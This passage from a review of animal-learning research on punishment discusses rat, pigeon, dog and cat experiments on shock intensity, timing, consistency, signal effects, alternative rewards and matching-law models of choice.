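In average number of presses, the two shocked groups were equally far below the unshocked group. By Boe and Church's percentage, the 0.5-milliampere group nearly caught up with the unshocked rats, while the 1.0-milliampere group stayed far behind. The measures differ partly because the 0.5-milliampere group had pressed less than the unshocked group even before the shocks, so 130 presses were a larger share of its earlier rate. In the 1.0-milliampere group, one rat probably pressed far more than the others and raised the average.

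Estes corrected for unequal starting rates by multiplying the punished group's presses by the ratio between the two groups' rates in the last session with food. For Silva's 0.5-milliampere rats, this raises the first hour from 25 presses to about 39 and the following eight hours from about 105 to about 166, compared with about 162 for the unshocked rats in those eight hours. On this measure, the rats given the weaker shock returned to the normal rate but did not exceed it, so they never made up for the presses they had missed in the first hour. They could be described as fully recovered or as having permanently lost a third of their presses. The exact figures mean little with so few animals, but a claim about recovery has to specify whether it concerns the rate or the total.

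When Silva looked at the presses in each session, the punished groups recovered and eventually matched the unpunished one. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, because after nine hours of sessions without food the unpunished rats were also pressing little, and any two groups will look alike if both have nearly stopped.

The choice of measure also affected the result of a 2016 experiment by Mayer and Carvalho Neto, which used hot air instead of shock. Each press in the first ten minutes of extinction turned on a stream of hot air for five seconds. Six rats were tested, and after four hours the punished and unpunished groups had made similar total presses, as in Skinner's experiment. But when the researchers calculated the results using Boe and Church's method, the punished rats had not caught up. Silva also used hot air, with twelve rats and nine hours of extinction, and the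 punished group finished at 46 percent and the unpunished group at 63 percent.

Shock often makes rats freeze, and a frozen rat cannot press a lever. Silva cites an experiment in which hot air did not make rats freeze, and they explored the box more than shocked rats did. The hot-air results therefore show that some lasting shortfall occurs even with a punisher that does not cause freezing, though it is smaller than after strong shock.

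The totals in these experiments all come from sessions in which presses earned no food. Skinner assumed that a rat uses up its tendency to press only by pressing. But a rat might also learn that the box no longer provides food by spending time there without getting any. If so, a rat that is too frightened to press in the first hour will be less inclined to press in the second, even if its fear has gone. It would make fewer presses in total even if the shock erased nothing it had learned about the lever. Boe and Church's result is therefore strong evidence against a fixed reserve of presses, but much weaker evidence that intense punishment eliminates a response.

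## Immediate punishment and punishment that depends on the response

In most of the experiments on intensity, the shock came immediately after the animal responded, and only if it responded. If Estes was right that punishment works mainly through fear, neither condition should matter much.

### Shocks unconnected to the lever

His evidence that shocks need not depend on pressing to reduce it came from comparing two experiments. In Experiment B, as Church describes it, rats first earned food by pressing on a variable-interval schedule averaging one minute. Then, for ten minutes, pressing earned no food and every press brought a brief "severe" shock. These rats pressed less than rats that had ten minutes of ordinary extinction. In Experiment I, rats with the same training got a shock about every thirty seconds for ten minutes, but never during a press or immediately after one. They also pressed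 less than unshocked rats, and the reduction was about as large as in Experiment B.

In Experiment I, no shock ever came right after a press, so pressing was briefly the safest thing a rat could do. A rat that had learned which of its actions preceded the shocks should have pressed more. Something else suppressed the rats' pressing, and conditioned fear of the box is the obvious explanation.

The comparison between the two experiments is rough, however. Church thought the data showed only that the two experiments produced suppression of the same order of magnitude. The rats in Experiment I got about twenty shocks each, whereas those in Experiment B got as many as their responses produced. Severe shock can also hide a difference by nearly stopping responding in both groups, so Church expected the difference to be clearest with weak shocks. He cited a 1961 study by Annau and Kamin, in which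 a signal for a 0.28-milliampere shock did not suppress responding, but the same shock reduced responding when the response itself produced it.

### Two experiments that found a difference

In 1956 Azrin trained pigeons to peck a key for food on a variable-interval schedule averaging three minutes. The key light switched between blue and orange every two minutes. Pecks earned food under both colors, but the birds got shocks only under orange. In one arrangement, the shock followed the first peck after a certain time under orange. In the other, it came after a certain time whether or not the bird pecked. Each shock lasted half a second at 600 volts, and a resistor kept the current below 5 milliamperes.

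The birds pecked far less under orange when the shocks depended on pecking than when they came regardless. A simple explanation is that stopping was worthwhile only when it prevented the shocks. When the shocks came regardless, a bird that stopped pecking lost food and was shocked anyway. The number of shocks can't explain the difference if the scheduled times were the same, because birds would then have received no more shocks when the shocks depended on pecking.

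Unlike Azrin, Orme-Johnson and Yarczower found in 1974 that pigeons' pecking was suppressed more when shocks came regardless of pecking than when they depended on it, according to Behaviorist Book Club's *Conditioned suppression, punishment, and aversion*, a short online summary of their work. The shocks were mild, so the result also goes against Church's expectation that weak shocks would favor punishment.

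Hunt and Brady's 1955 experiment with rats is more useful for studying recovery because it continued after the shocks ended. The rats pressed a lever for food on a variable-interval schedule averaging one minute, in twelve-minute sessions. During some sessions, a signal came on for three minutes. In one group, every press during the signal brought a 1.5-milliampere shock. The other group received two brief shocks of the same strength at the end of the signal, whether or not they had pressed. Between these sessions, the rats had others with neither signal nor shock, and the experiment finished with ten days of extinction.

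Both groups almost completely stopped pressing during the signal, so counting presses during the signal would have shown little difference between them. But the rats that got shocks regardless of pressing crouched, froze and defecated, while those that got shocks for pressing kept starting to press the lever and then stopping. The first group also pressed less in sessions without the signal, which suggests that their fear had spread to the whole box.

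Church writes that in the last phase, too, the groups differed, with considerably greater "resistance to extinction" in the group whose shocks did not depend on pressing. He probably means that the suppression resisted extinction, though the phrase could also refer to the pressing, which would have the opposite implication for how long the effects of punishment last. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, write that the effects of punishment extinguish quickly and those of conditioned fear slowly, and that punished behavior often returns rapidly once responses stop producing the punisher.

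If so, it is surprising that the punished rats recovered sooner. They had to press again to discover that the shocks were over, while the rats in the other group could learn it whenever the signal ended without a shock, even if they sat still. Perhaps the punished rats had never really stopped trying to press, and a rat that keeps starting to press will probably complete a press before long.

The number of shocks could also explain why suppression lasted longer in one group than in the other. A punished rat that stopped pressing during the signal got no more shocks, while each rat in the other group kept getting two every time the signal ended, so the second group may have had more shocks to be afraid of. Hunt and Brady's experiment gives some reason to think that suppression is more precise but shorter-lived when the shocks depend on the response. It does not show that the dependence itself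 made the suppression shorter.

Two studies of pigeons by Hoffman and colleagues fit the same pattern. In the first, from 1965, shocks that depended on pecking during a tone stopped the pecking faster, but it also came back faster, according to Behaviorist Book Club's *Stimulus Aspects of Aversive Controls*. Behaviorist Book Club also reports that in the second, from 1966, a tone that had once preceded shock still suppressed pecking about five years later. Fear of a signal can evidently last for much of a pigeon's life. Shocks that the animal cannot control might therefore make suppression last longer, but they would also make the animal afraid of much more than the response.

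### How quickly the shock must follow

A shock can depend on a response and still come long after it. John Watson, the founder of behaviorism, wrote in 1924 that it was "ridiculous" to think that a licking in the evening would prevent a child from repeating what he had done that morning. Experiments with rats suggest that even a delay of several seconds matters.

Kamin published the clearest of these in 1959. He put rats in a shuttlebox, a box with two halves, and turned on a signal. A rat that crossed to the other half within ten seconds avoided a shock of 1.1 milliamperes. Once a rat had done this eleven times in a row, Kamin reversed the rule, so that staying was safe and crossing within the ten seconds brought a shock. Depending on the group, the shock came 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds after the crossing. Another group got no shocks at all.

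The longer the delay, the more times the rats crossed before they stopped. Psychologists call this the delay-of-punishment gradient. Even the rats with a forty-second delay crossed considerably less than the rats that got no shocks. Kamin took this as a sign that shocks have a general emotional effect, apart from their connection with crossing. He may be right, but a rat might also connect a crossing with a shock forty seconds later, if only weakly. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need another group that got shocks at times unrelated to crossing.

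Kamin's rats had learned to cross in order to avoid shock, which makes them unusual subjects for a study of punishment. Solomon warns that punishing such a response with the same unpleasant stimulus often strengthens it at first. He cites a 1961 experiment in which Carlsmith trained some rats to run to avoid shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn. The rats stopped running sooner when they were punished with the stimulus they had not been trained to avoid, probably because a rat trained to flee from shock takes a shock as a sign that the danger is still there. Late shocks could have kept Kamin's rats crossing for the same reason, which would make the gradient steeper than for a response that earns food.

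An experiment that Mowrer and Ullman published in 1945 avoids this problem. They trained rats to go to a food cup and eat while a three-second buzzer sounded. They then gave a two-second shock to any rat that ate before the buzzer stopped. Rats that waited until it stopped could eat safely. The shock came 3, 6 or 12 seconds after the buzzer started, and the later it came, the less often the rats waited. The punished response earned food and the rats had to wait only three seconds to avoid the shock, but delaying the shock by several seconds still made them worse at avoiding it.

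Other researchers have found gradients in alleys, mazes and lever boxes, although Church notes that Bevan and Dukes found none in 1955. The usual explanation is that a rat does other things between the response and a delayed shock, so the shock follows those more closely than it follows the response. Kamin, and Mowrer and Ullman, measured responding while the shocks were still in effect, so their results do not show whether prompt shocks also delay recovery.

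### Animals that stopped eating

The most dramatic effects of timing come from experiments on eating. In a study published in 1950, Lichtenstein trained ten dogs to eat pellets while standing in a stock, a frame that held them in place. He then gave each dog a two-second, 85-volt shock to the foreleg when it began to eat. The dogs stopped eating after an average of 1.7 shocks and ate nothing in the stock over the next three days, though he offered them food there twenty times a day. Three other dogs got the shock when the food appeared, before they had started eating, and they kept eating in the stock.

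Church suggests that a dog in the second group might be afraid of the food but "not afraid to eat it". Both groups had been shocked in the same stock with food in front of them, so if fear of the surroundings were the whole explanation, both should have refused to eat.

But the two groups also differed in the order of events, because the dogs that got the shock first received food after it. Solomon describes how a cat will learn to treat a shock as a sign that food is available and start eating within five seconds of it, with no apparent loss of appetite. If the shock comes while the cat is eating, it cries out, retreats and is slow to eat there again. Food that follows a shock can make the shock less unpleasant, which is called counterconditioning. Lichtenstein's three dogs may have kept eating because the shock came before food, and not because the shocks were independent of what they did.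 Three dogs are also too few to settle the matter.

The cats Masserman described in 1943 went without eating in the apparatus for much longer. They got a brief blast of air or an electric shock as they ate, and most then refused to eat there for months, although they were not punished again and even when they were severely deprived of food. Solomon goes further, writing that moderate shock can "permanently" suppress eating in dogs and cats, and cites Lichtenstein and Masserman. But a cat that refuses food in one box for months must be eating somewhere else, so it has not lost the ability or the inclination to eat.

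These cases show that factors other than intensity can make suppression last. Solomon was surprised that eating, which an animal needs to survive, was so easy to suppress, and he suspected that the close timing of the shock was responsible. A rat shocked for pressing a lever receives the shock before it walks to the tray and eats. A shock during eating coincides with the taste of the food and with hunger, and may turn both into signals for fear. Solomon admitted that this was speculation.

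### Why yoked controls can mislead

Neither Azrin nor Hunt and Brady matched the number and timing of shocks between their groups. A yoked control would correct this. The experimenter pairs each rat with a partner, and every press by the first rat gives both of them a shock. Both rats get the same shocks at the same times, but only the first rat's shocks depend on its own pressing.

Church argued that this design could produce a difference even if the dependence had no effect. Suppose any shock suppresses pressing, whichever rat causes it, and rats differ only in how many shocks they need before they stop for good. One rat in a pair needs two and the other needs six (the numbers are invented).

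| Rat whose presses produce the shocks | What happens to that rat | What happens to its partner |
|---|---|---|
| The hardier one | Stops after six shocks | Stops after two shocks |
| The more sensitive one | Stops after two shocks | Gets only two shocks and keeps pressing |

If the experimenter assigns the roles at random, half the pairs will be of each kind. Every rat that controls the shocks eventually stops pressing, because its presses keep producing shocks until it does. Half the partners never get enough shocks to stop. The average rate of pressing will therefore be lower among the rats that control the shocks, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that shocks work better when they depend on the response.

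Counting only which rat in each pair pressed more, not by how much, might avoid this problem, since the two kinds of pair in this example would cancel out. Church objected that this works only if each rat's sensitivity to shock stays constant, which he thought unreasonable. If fear varies over time, the rat that controls the shocks gets a new one whenever its fear has worn off enough for it to press again, while its partner gets shocks at times unrelated to the partner's own fear.

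A better comparison uses two responses by the same animal. In their 2018 review, Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues recommend rewarding presses on two levers and punishing presses on only one. Fear of the box should reduce pressing on both, so a drop on the punished lever alone suggests that the rat has learned that pressing that lever brings punishment. However, the rat might just fear that side of the box. To rule this out, an experimenter can reward two ways of moving a single lever, such as lifting it and pressing it, and punish only one.

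### Rats that fear the shock and keep pressing

Some rats continue to press a punished lever much more than others. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, used two levers to find out why. These rats might mind the shock less, want the food more, or dislike the shock as much as other rats but fail to connect it with the lever.

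The researchers trained 48 rats to press two levers for food. For the next six days both levers still produced food, but one also turned on a ten-second signal that ended with a half-second shock. The other turned on a different signal that ended without a shock. Each lever produced its signal on a variable-interval schedule averaging one minute. The researchers could therefore measure two kinds of learning in each rat. If a rat pressed less while the shock signal was on, it had learned to fear the signal. If it pressed the punished lever less at other times, and the safe lever as much as before, it had learned to avoid the punished lever.

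A statistical procedure grouped the rats by similarity of behavior, placing 15 in a punishment-sensitive group and 33 in an insensitive one. The sensitive rats largely avoided the punished lever and pressed the safe one about as much as before. The insensitive rats pressed both levers somewhat less. The two groups had pressed equally often before the shocks began, so greater interest in food is unlikely to explain why the insensitive rats kept pressing the punished lever. The two groups also showed similar fear of the shock signal. The insensitive rats behaved much as rats would if the shocks had no connection with either lever.

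The comparison of fear may be flawed. The shocks began at 0.3 milliamperes, and the researchers raised them in steps, to as much as 0.6, for rats whose pressing had not decreased. The insensitive rats tended to get larger increases, which could have made up for a lower sensitivity to shock. However, shock intensity did not predict how much fear or suppression a rat showed on the last day, so the larger increases are probably not the main explanation.

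Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues conclude that the insensitive rats most likely failed to learn that pressing caused the shock. They also consider whether these rats knew the connection but could not stop themselves. This explanation is less attractive because the rats did hold back during the shock signal, so any such failure would have to be specific to the punished lever. However, the study did not directly test what the rats knew. The division into two kinds of rat is also uncertain. Sorting the same rats into three groups fitted the data about as well, and produced a third group of four females that at first stopped pressing both levers and only later returned to the safe one.

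The experiment also made the connection between press and shock hard to learn. The shock came about ten seconds after the press that caused it, with a signal in between, and the 2018 review notes that such a signal can slow an animal's learning about its own response. Most presses on the punished lever had no bad consequence, because the shock signal was available only about once a minute. The researchers thought this sparse schedule probably increased the number of insensitive rats, although others have found rats that tolerate punishment for drug rewards even when response and punisher are more tightly connected. If every press had brought an immediate shock, many of the 33 might have learned to avoid the lever.

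## Consistent punishment and what its absence signals

Punishment generally suppresses lever pressing most when a shock follows every press, as expected if rats are slow to connect the lever with shocks that follow only some presses. But once the shocks stop, pressing can return sooner than it does after intermittent punishment.

### How many responses per shock

Azrin, Holz and Hake (1963), in *Fixed-ratio punishment*, trained pigeons to peck a key for food on a variable-interval schedule and shocked them after a fixed number of pecks. Kling (1970), in *Punishment Correlations in a Multiple Schedule*, reports that food became available every two minutes on average and that the number of pecks per shock was 1, 100, 200, 300, 500 or 1,000.

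When every peck brought a shock, the birds pecked less for as long as the shocks continued. When only some pecks brought a shock, pecking fell more slowly and less far, and it partly recovered while the shocks continued. Stronger shocks reduced pecking more, and pecking was harder to suppress in hungrier birds.

At first, the birds on the intermittent schedules slowed down after each shock and then pecked faster and faster until the next one. Later they settled into a steady, reduced rate. This is a little surprising, because on a 100-peck schedule the first 99 pecks after a shock bring no further shock. A bird that had learned this would peck quickly after a shock and slow down as the next one approached.

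A shock for every peck should have the largest effect because the pigeon then avoids the most shocks by slowing down. Suppose a pigeon pecks 3,000 times an hour (an invented figure) and slows to 300. On this food schedule it loses only two or three of its thirty or so rewards. It also avoids 2,700 shocks an hour if every peck brings a shock, but fewer than three if only every thousandth peck does.

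This suggests that the number of shocks per reward matters, and Kling describes two experiments that fit this idea. In 1967 Church and Raymond gave some rats food about every twelve seconds and others about every five minutes, and shocked both groups about every two minutes. The shocks suppressed responding more in the rats fed less often, which received roughly 2.5 shocks per reward, while the others received about one shock per ten rewards. In 1968 Holz rewarded responses on two keys at different rates and punished every response. The number of shocks per reward was similar on the two keys, and responding fell by about the same proportion on both.

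The advantage of consistent punishment may also depend on the response still being rewarded. In *Reward-punishment relationships*, Beecroft, Kruger and Fisher shocked rats for every response, every fourth or every sixteenth. Rats shocked for every response or every fourth soon stopped responding. Those shocked for every sixteenth kept responding, earned a substantial number of food pellets and received more shocks in total. But when the experimenters withheld food, even shocks for every sixteenth response quickly stopped the rats.

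Occasional punishment also has a weak effect on people. Kaufman (1966), in *Intermittent punishment of responding maintained by variable ratio reinforcement*, tested five students with a shock that stopped them from responding altogether when it followed every response. When the shock followed only some responses, it had no effect on three of the students.

Punishing every response with a shock does not guarantee steady suppression, however. In *Recovery of responses during mild punishment*, Rachlin (1966) gave pigeons a mild shock for every peck under one of two signals. They pecked less at first, but eventually pecked as fast under that signal as under the other. Kling punished three rats for every press with a shock of about 0.25 milliamperes. In two of them, pressing fell at first by 19 and 49 percent and then recovered, and in the third it fell by 57 percent and nearly recovered. An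 equipment fault exposed another three rats to 110 volts instead of the planned 34, and they made fewer than 25 punished presses each in eight sessions.

### Why recovery can be faster after consistent punishment

When Azrin and colleagues turned off the shocks, the birds returned to their old rate of pecking. According to Kling, the return was sudden if every peck had brought a shock and more gradual if only some had. Pecking also rose temporarily above the old rate. Kling writes at one point that this rise followed only continuous punishment, but Azrin and colleagues list it among the effects of intermittent punishment too.

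The difference in speed makes sense if recovery depends on noticing that the shocks have stopped. For a bird that has received a shock for every peck, the first peck without one is unusual. A bird on a 1,000-peck schedule can peck hundreds of times without a shock while the schedule is still in effect, so it needs far more pecks to detect the change. Intermittent reward has a similar effect in extinction, where animals that earned food only occasionally tend to keep responding longer than animals that earned it every time.

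On this explanation, consistent punishment is more effective while it continues, but the suppression it produces is no more durable. A parent who always punishes a child for swearing may hear less of it than one who punishes it occasionally, but the child will notice sooner when the punishment stops.

The evidence is mixed, though. In *The effect of constant and intermittent punishment on cyclic FR-15 performance*, Quirt found that rats recovered faster from intermittent punishment than from constant punishment, possibly because constant punishment can suppress responding so much that the animal rarely tests whether the shock is still on. The effects of consistent punishment might then wear off quickly if it is mild but last if it is severe, as Kling's accidental 110-volt group suggests. But Kling stopped testing those rats after eight sessions, so they provide no evidence about recovery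 after the shocks ended.

The amount of suppression also complicates comparisons of how quickly responding recovers after punishment ends. Intermittent punishment usually reduces responding less than consistent punishment does, so an animal punished intermittently could return to its old rate sooner even if it takes longer to notice that punishment has ended.

### A history of occasional punishment

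Occasional punishment can also make an animal harder to discourage later. Linden (1976), in *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*, trained rats to approach a goal in six trials a day. On two, three or four of these trials, some rats received a shock of 150 or 175 volts, while others received no reward. When rewards later stopped for good, both sets of rats persisted longer than rats that had received a reward on every trial and no shocks.

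Linden favors counterconditioning as the explanation. A rat that expects a possible shock or disappointment, approaches anyway and then gets food comes to associate that expectation with food. The same unpleasant expectation returns in extinction, but it no longer deters the rat. An animal that has only been rewarded has had no practice at continuing despite that expectation.

In the 1960s Brown and Wagner, among others, found that rats resisted continuous punishment better if they had earlier been punished intermittently. This resembles Miller's finding that rats kept running through a strong shock if it had increased gradually. Punishment that starts out occasional and becomes consistent may therefore suppress behavior less than punishment that is consistent from the start.

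### When shock means food

A shock is unpleasant, but an animal can also use it as information. In Muenzinger's 1934 experiment, rats shocked for wrong choices learned faster than unshocked rats. Kling reports that rats shocked for correct choices did too, and learned nearly as fast as the group shocked for errors. Punishment of errors cannot explain this second result. Muenzinger and his colleagues came to think that a mild shock made the rats attend to the relevant cues. Fowler and Wischner later found that rats shocked for both right and wrong choices did no better than unshocked rats, which suggests that the shock helped because it distinguished one choice from the other.

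Kling describes the procedure in Holz and Azrin's *Discriminative properties of punishment* (1961). Each day the animals had one session in which responses earned food every two minutes on average and every response brought a shock, and a two-hour session with neither food nor shock. In the sessions with shock, responding fell to about half its former rate and then recovered completely. After three weeks, the animals responded more in those sessions than in the ones without shock.

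Holz and Azrin then added ten minutes of shock to the middle of the sessions without food. The animals responded faster during the shock and slowed down again when it stopped. Shock had accompanied food for three weeks, so the animals evidently treated it as a sign that responding would produce food.

Holz and Azrin also reversed the arrangement, so that shocks came only in the sessions without food. When they temporarily removed the shocks from those sessions, responding increased. This would be expected if shock had become a sign of no food, but it is weaker evidence than the first result. Removing a shock can increase responding simply because the shock was unpleasant, but unpleasantness cannot explain an increase when a shock is added.

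The effect depends on when the shock comes. In *Interactions between the discriminative and aversive properties of punishment*, Holz and Azrin (1962) used a fixed-interval schedule and punished every response during only part of the wait for food. According to Kling, responding sped up when the shocks came in the last quarter of the interval, just before food was due. It declined when they came in the third quarter or throughout the first three quarters.

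The effect of a shock also depends on its strength. Kling cites a 1967 experiment by Murray and Nevin in which rats pressed one lever to turn on a light and then another to get water. Half the presses that turned on the light also brought a shock. When a 0.4-milliampere shock meant that water would be available, the rats pressed the first lever more than they had before the shocks began. When the same shock meant that there would be no water, they generally pressed it less. At 0.8 milliamperes, they pressed it much less whether or not the shock signaled water.

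Kling tried to produce the signal effect and failed. A light showed when food was easy to earn, and some of the rats also received shocks for pressing during that period. If they had learned that shock meant food, moving the shocks to the other period should have made them press more there. None of his comparisons showed this increase. His best explanation was that the light already showed the rats which period they were in, so the shock gave them no new information. In Holz and Azrin's sessions, the shock was a better guide to whether food was available.

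### Estes's rats reconsidered

Estes began the shocks when the food stopped, so Azrin and Holz suggested that shock had become a sign of no food. On this explanation, the rats that went back to pressing were responding to a misleading cue, the absence of shock, more than recovering from punishment.

Estes rejected a related idea because his rats recovered relatively less after stronger shocks. But stronger shocks may also leave more fear, which would reduce lever pressing regardless of what the rats expected about food, so his objection is not decisive.

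Shahan and colleagues tested the signal explanation by varying when shocks occurred in relation to food. They used three groups of rats and four phases, with food available only in the first phase.

| Group | Phase 1: food | Phase 2: no food | Phase 3: no food | Phase 4: no food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
| Second | Shock | No shock | Shock | No shock |
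| Third | No shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |

The third group had the same sequence as Estes's rats. Shock began when food stopped, so when the shocks ended in the third phase, the rats could have taken this as a sign that food was back. The first group had been shocked both when food was available and when it wasn't, and had never earned food without shock. If these rats responded more when the shocks ended, a belief that food had returned would be an unlikely explanation.

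The second group best separates the two explanations. These rats had earned food only while receiving shocks, and the food and shocks had stopped at the same time. If shock had become a sign of food, its return in the third phase should have made the rats respond more, as Holz and Azrin's animals did, whereas they should have responded less if they reacted only to its unpleasantness.

Shahan and colleagues found some evidence that shock acted as a signal in the third group, which supports part of Azrin and Holz's interpretation of Estes. But they attributed all the other changes in responding to the aversive effect of shock when it began or ended. So the signal can contribute to recovery in an experiment like Estes's, but recovery does not depend on it.

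Rachlin found similar evidence in pigeons. After their pecking had recovered despite continued mild punishment, he stopped the food but kept the shocks. The birds stopped pecking sooner under the punished signal than under the unpunished one, so the shock was still aversive even though it no longer visibly reduced pecking for food. When he stopped the shocks too, the birds kept pecking longer under the previously punished signal. They had learned to peck for food while being shocked, so the end of the shocks was a poor sign that food was available. However, in Kling's account, the shocks ended only after a phase of shock without food, when the birds could have learned that shock meant no food.

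Shahan and colleagues accept that punishment may often have temporary effects, but they object to the conclusion Estes and others drew from this, that punishment and reward must work in fundamentally different ways. They think this conclusion wrongly assumed that reward directly strengthens a response and leaves something lasting behind. A rat also presses less when food stops, and nobody takes this to show that food had only an indirect effect on pressing. If reward and punishment both influence behavior through the consequences an animal currently has reason to expect, recovery after the shocks end is no more puzzling than extinction after the food ends. When suppression outlasts the shocks, this view needs a further explanation, such as that the animal stopped responding altogether.

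## Punishment when another response earns the reward

*Punishment and Its Putative Fallout* (Fontes and Shahan, 2020) reports that Murray Sidman, in *Coercion and Its Fallout*, argued against punishment partly because the suppression it produces is temporary. But Solomon had pointed out that most experiments in which suppression was temporary gave the animal no other way to get the reward.

A rat with only one lever goes hungry if it avoids that lever. If a second lever produces pellets without shocks, the rat can avoid the first indefinitely and still eat, so it may never learn that the first lever has stopped delivering shocks.

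### A second route to food

In 1943 Whiting and Mowrer taught rats one route to food and then punished them for taking it. Once the rats had stopped using that route, the experimenters opened a new one to the food, and the rats did not go back to the old one. Solomon concluded that even very mild punishment can suppress a response for a very long time if the animal has a new way to reach the same goal.

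The result is weak evidence about whether the rats had forgotten the old route. They may have remembered it and had no reason to take it. Closing the new route would have been a better test, because the rats would then have needed the old one.

Solomon describes something like this test in preliminary observations of laboratory puppies. His group hit the puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. He reports that the puppies would later starve to death when given only horsemeat, though they ate pellets eagerly. Here the suppression continued after the pellets were gone. But Solomon gives no numbers, and a puppy that never touches the meat cannot learn that eating it is now safe.

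His other example is housebreaking. Punishment can reliably stop a dog from urinating indoors as long as the dog can urinate outdoors without being punished. The suppression may last for the rest of the dog's life, but the dog has obviously not lost the response.

### Cocaine with and without sugar

Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, compared punished rats with and without an alternative reward. The rats pressed a "seeking" lever until, after about two minutes on average, a press gave them access to a "taking" lever. One press on the taking lever delivered cocaine into a vein. Both levers then became unavailable for ten minutes.

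During punishment, the rats received a 0.5-milliampere shock for half a second instead of cocaine on a random half of these cycles. Some rats got the shock for seeking and others for taking. Some rats could also poke their noses into a recess for sugar solution, which became available about once a minute.

When the rats had no sugar, shocks for taking reduced completed cycles less than shocks for seeking did, but the two were about equally effective when sugar was available. Rats with access to the taking lever almost ignored the sugar before punishment, but responded mostly for sugar once taking brought shocks.

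In a second experiment, 105 rats had access to cocaine for either one or six hours a day for about two weeks. The six-hour group gradually took more. The researchers then punished seeking in all the rats. Punishment suppressed seeking less in the six-hour group when no sugar was available, but the two groups completed similar numbers of cycles when it was. Sugar had not detectably changed cocaine seeking before the shocks began, so it seems to have mattered mainly in combination with punishment.

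A minority of rats still made more than 100 seeking responses per session in the last four days of punishment. They were more common among the rats with six-hour access, though the statistical evidence for this was borderline. Sugar did not reduce their proportion. These rats responded for sugar about as much as the others did, so a lack of interest in sugar does not explain their persistence.

Pelloux and colleagues suggest that long exposure to cocaine had turned seeking the drug into a habit, which the rats performed with little regard for its consequences. A choice between two rewards might have made most of the rats sensitive to the consequences again. This is speculative, since the experiment did not separately test whether seeking had become a habit.

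The shocks also replaced half the cocaine rewards, so seeking may have declined partly because it produced less cocaine. That loss cannot easily explain the effect of sugar, because rats with and without sugar faced the same loss. The results show that an alternative can strengthen suppression during punishment, but the shocks continued until the end of the experiment, so it did not test whether an alternative prevents recovery afterwards.

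### Two formulas for choice

An experiment that records only the punished response cannot show what the animal does instead. In *Punishment: Method and Theory*, Dunham (1971) proposed recording several responses at once, partly to check untested assumptions in earlier theories of punishment.

Many experiments on choice use two keys or levers, each with its own variable-interval schedule. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein found that pigeons divided their pecks between two keys roughly in proportion to the food they obtained from each. Psychologists call this the matching law. If response 1 earns 40 rewards an hour and response 2 earns 20, response 1 should make up 40/60, or 0.67, of all responses.

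There are two simple ways to add punishment to this law. Let R1 and R2 be the rates of reward for the two responses, and P1 and P2 the rates of punishment. The punishment rates have to be in units of reward. If one shock offsets half a pellet, 20 shocks an hour count as 10 pellets an hour.

According to direct suppression, punishment reduces the value of the response that produces it:

**Share of response 1 = (R1 − P1) / [(R1 − P1) + (R2 − P2)]**

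According to competitive suppression, punishment for one response makes the other more attractive, as if the other had earned extra rewards:

**Share of response 1 = (R1 + P2) / (R1 + R2 + P1 + P2)**

Competitive suppression is close to the idea that animals learn to avoid punishment by doing something else. In the example above, suppose that each response also brings punishment equivalent to 10 rewards an hour. Direct suppression subtracts 10 from each response, which removes a quarter of the value of response 1 but half the value of response 2. The preference for response 1 therefore becomes stronger, and its share is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. Competitive suppression adds 10 to each response instead, which makes their values more alike and gives response 1 a share of 50/(50 + 30), or 0.625.

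| Rewards per hour for responses 1 and 2 | Punishment for responses 1 and 2, in units of reward | Share of response 1, direct suppression | Share of response 1, competitive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40 and 20 | 10 and 10 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 40 and 20 | 10 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 40 and 40 | 10 and 0 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 40 and 40 | 10 and 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

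Deluty proposed the competitive formula in 1976 after an experiment with three rats. *Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment* (Klapes, 2020) describes the experiment in detail. Each of two levers produced about 40 food pellets an hour. The first lever also produced about 10 shocks an hour, while the shock rate on the second varied from 0 to 20 an hour. As shocks on the second lever increased, the rats pressed the first lever more, although it still produced the same amount of food.

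But direct suppression also predicts a shift toward the first lever. The last two rows of the table use Deluty's lowest and highest shock rates on the second lever, counting each shock as one reward, and both formulas give response 1 a larger share in the last row than in the row above it. Lie and Alsop (2007), in *Reinforcement and Punishment in Behavioral Models of Signal Detection*, also judged that Deluty's experiment did not test the two models effectively.

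A 1978 study by Bradshaw and colleagues is ambiguous for a similar reason. Four people pressed a lever for pennies, and in some sessions pressing occasionally cost them a penny. The researchers used Herrnstein's equation for a single response, B = kR/(R + Re), where B is the rate of responding, k is its maximum, R is the reward for pressing and Re is the value of everything else the person could do. Losses raised the estimate of Re but did not change k. Klapes counts this as support for competitive suppression, because losses seemed to make other activities more attractive. However, direct suppression would also raise the estimate of Re. It would subtract the losses, P, from R, so responding would reach half its maximum when R equals Re + P instead of Re, and the original equation would treat that increase as a larger Re.

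### Tests with pigeons and people

An experimenter can separate the models by rewarding two responses unequally and punishing them equally. In *Toward a quantitative theory of punishment*, de Villiers (1980) did this with six pigeons. For three of them, one key produced food about once a minute and the other about once every three minutes. The remaining three pigeons could earn three-quarters of their food on one key. De Villiers split the shocks equally between the keys, with one about every thirty seconds overall, and varied their strength.

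As direct suppression predicts, all six pigeons overmatched, meaning that they favored the richer key by more than its share of the food. Klapes also compared each bird's preference before and during punishment, and these results were slightly less uniform. One bird in the first group shifted toward the leaner key when the shocks began, and two in the second group shifted toward the richer key in only two of their three punishment conditions.

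The direct formula also applies only while rewards outweigh punishment on both keys, because it cannot give a sensible share when a response has negative value. At the scheduled rates, the leaner key for the first three birds produced about 20 rewards and 60 shocks an hour. If each shock offset a third of a reward or more, that key would have zero or negative value.

Farley published three more experiments with pigeons in 1980. In the first, three birds worked on five pairs of food schedules, with shocks about every thirty seconds on each key. The birds again favored the richer key more strongly under punishment.

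In the second, six birds pecked less overall at every rate of punishment than without it. The competitive formula treats shocks as extra reward, so according to Klapes it predicts more total pecking as shocks increase. The result is strong evidence against that version of the model but weaker evidence against competition in general, because shocks on both keys might make a bird more inclined to do something other than peck.

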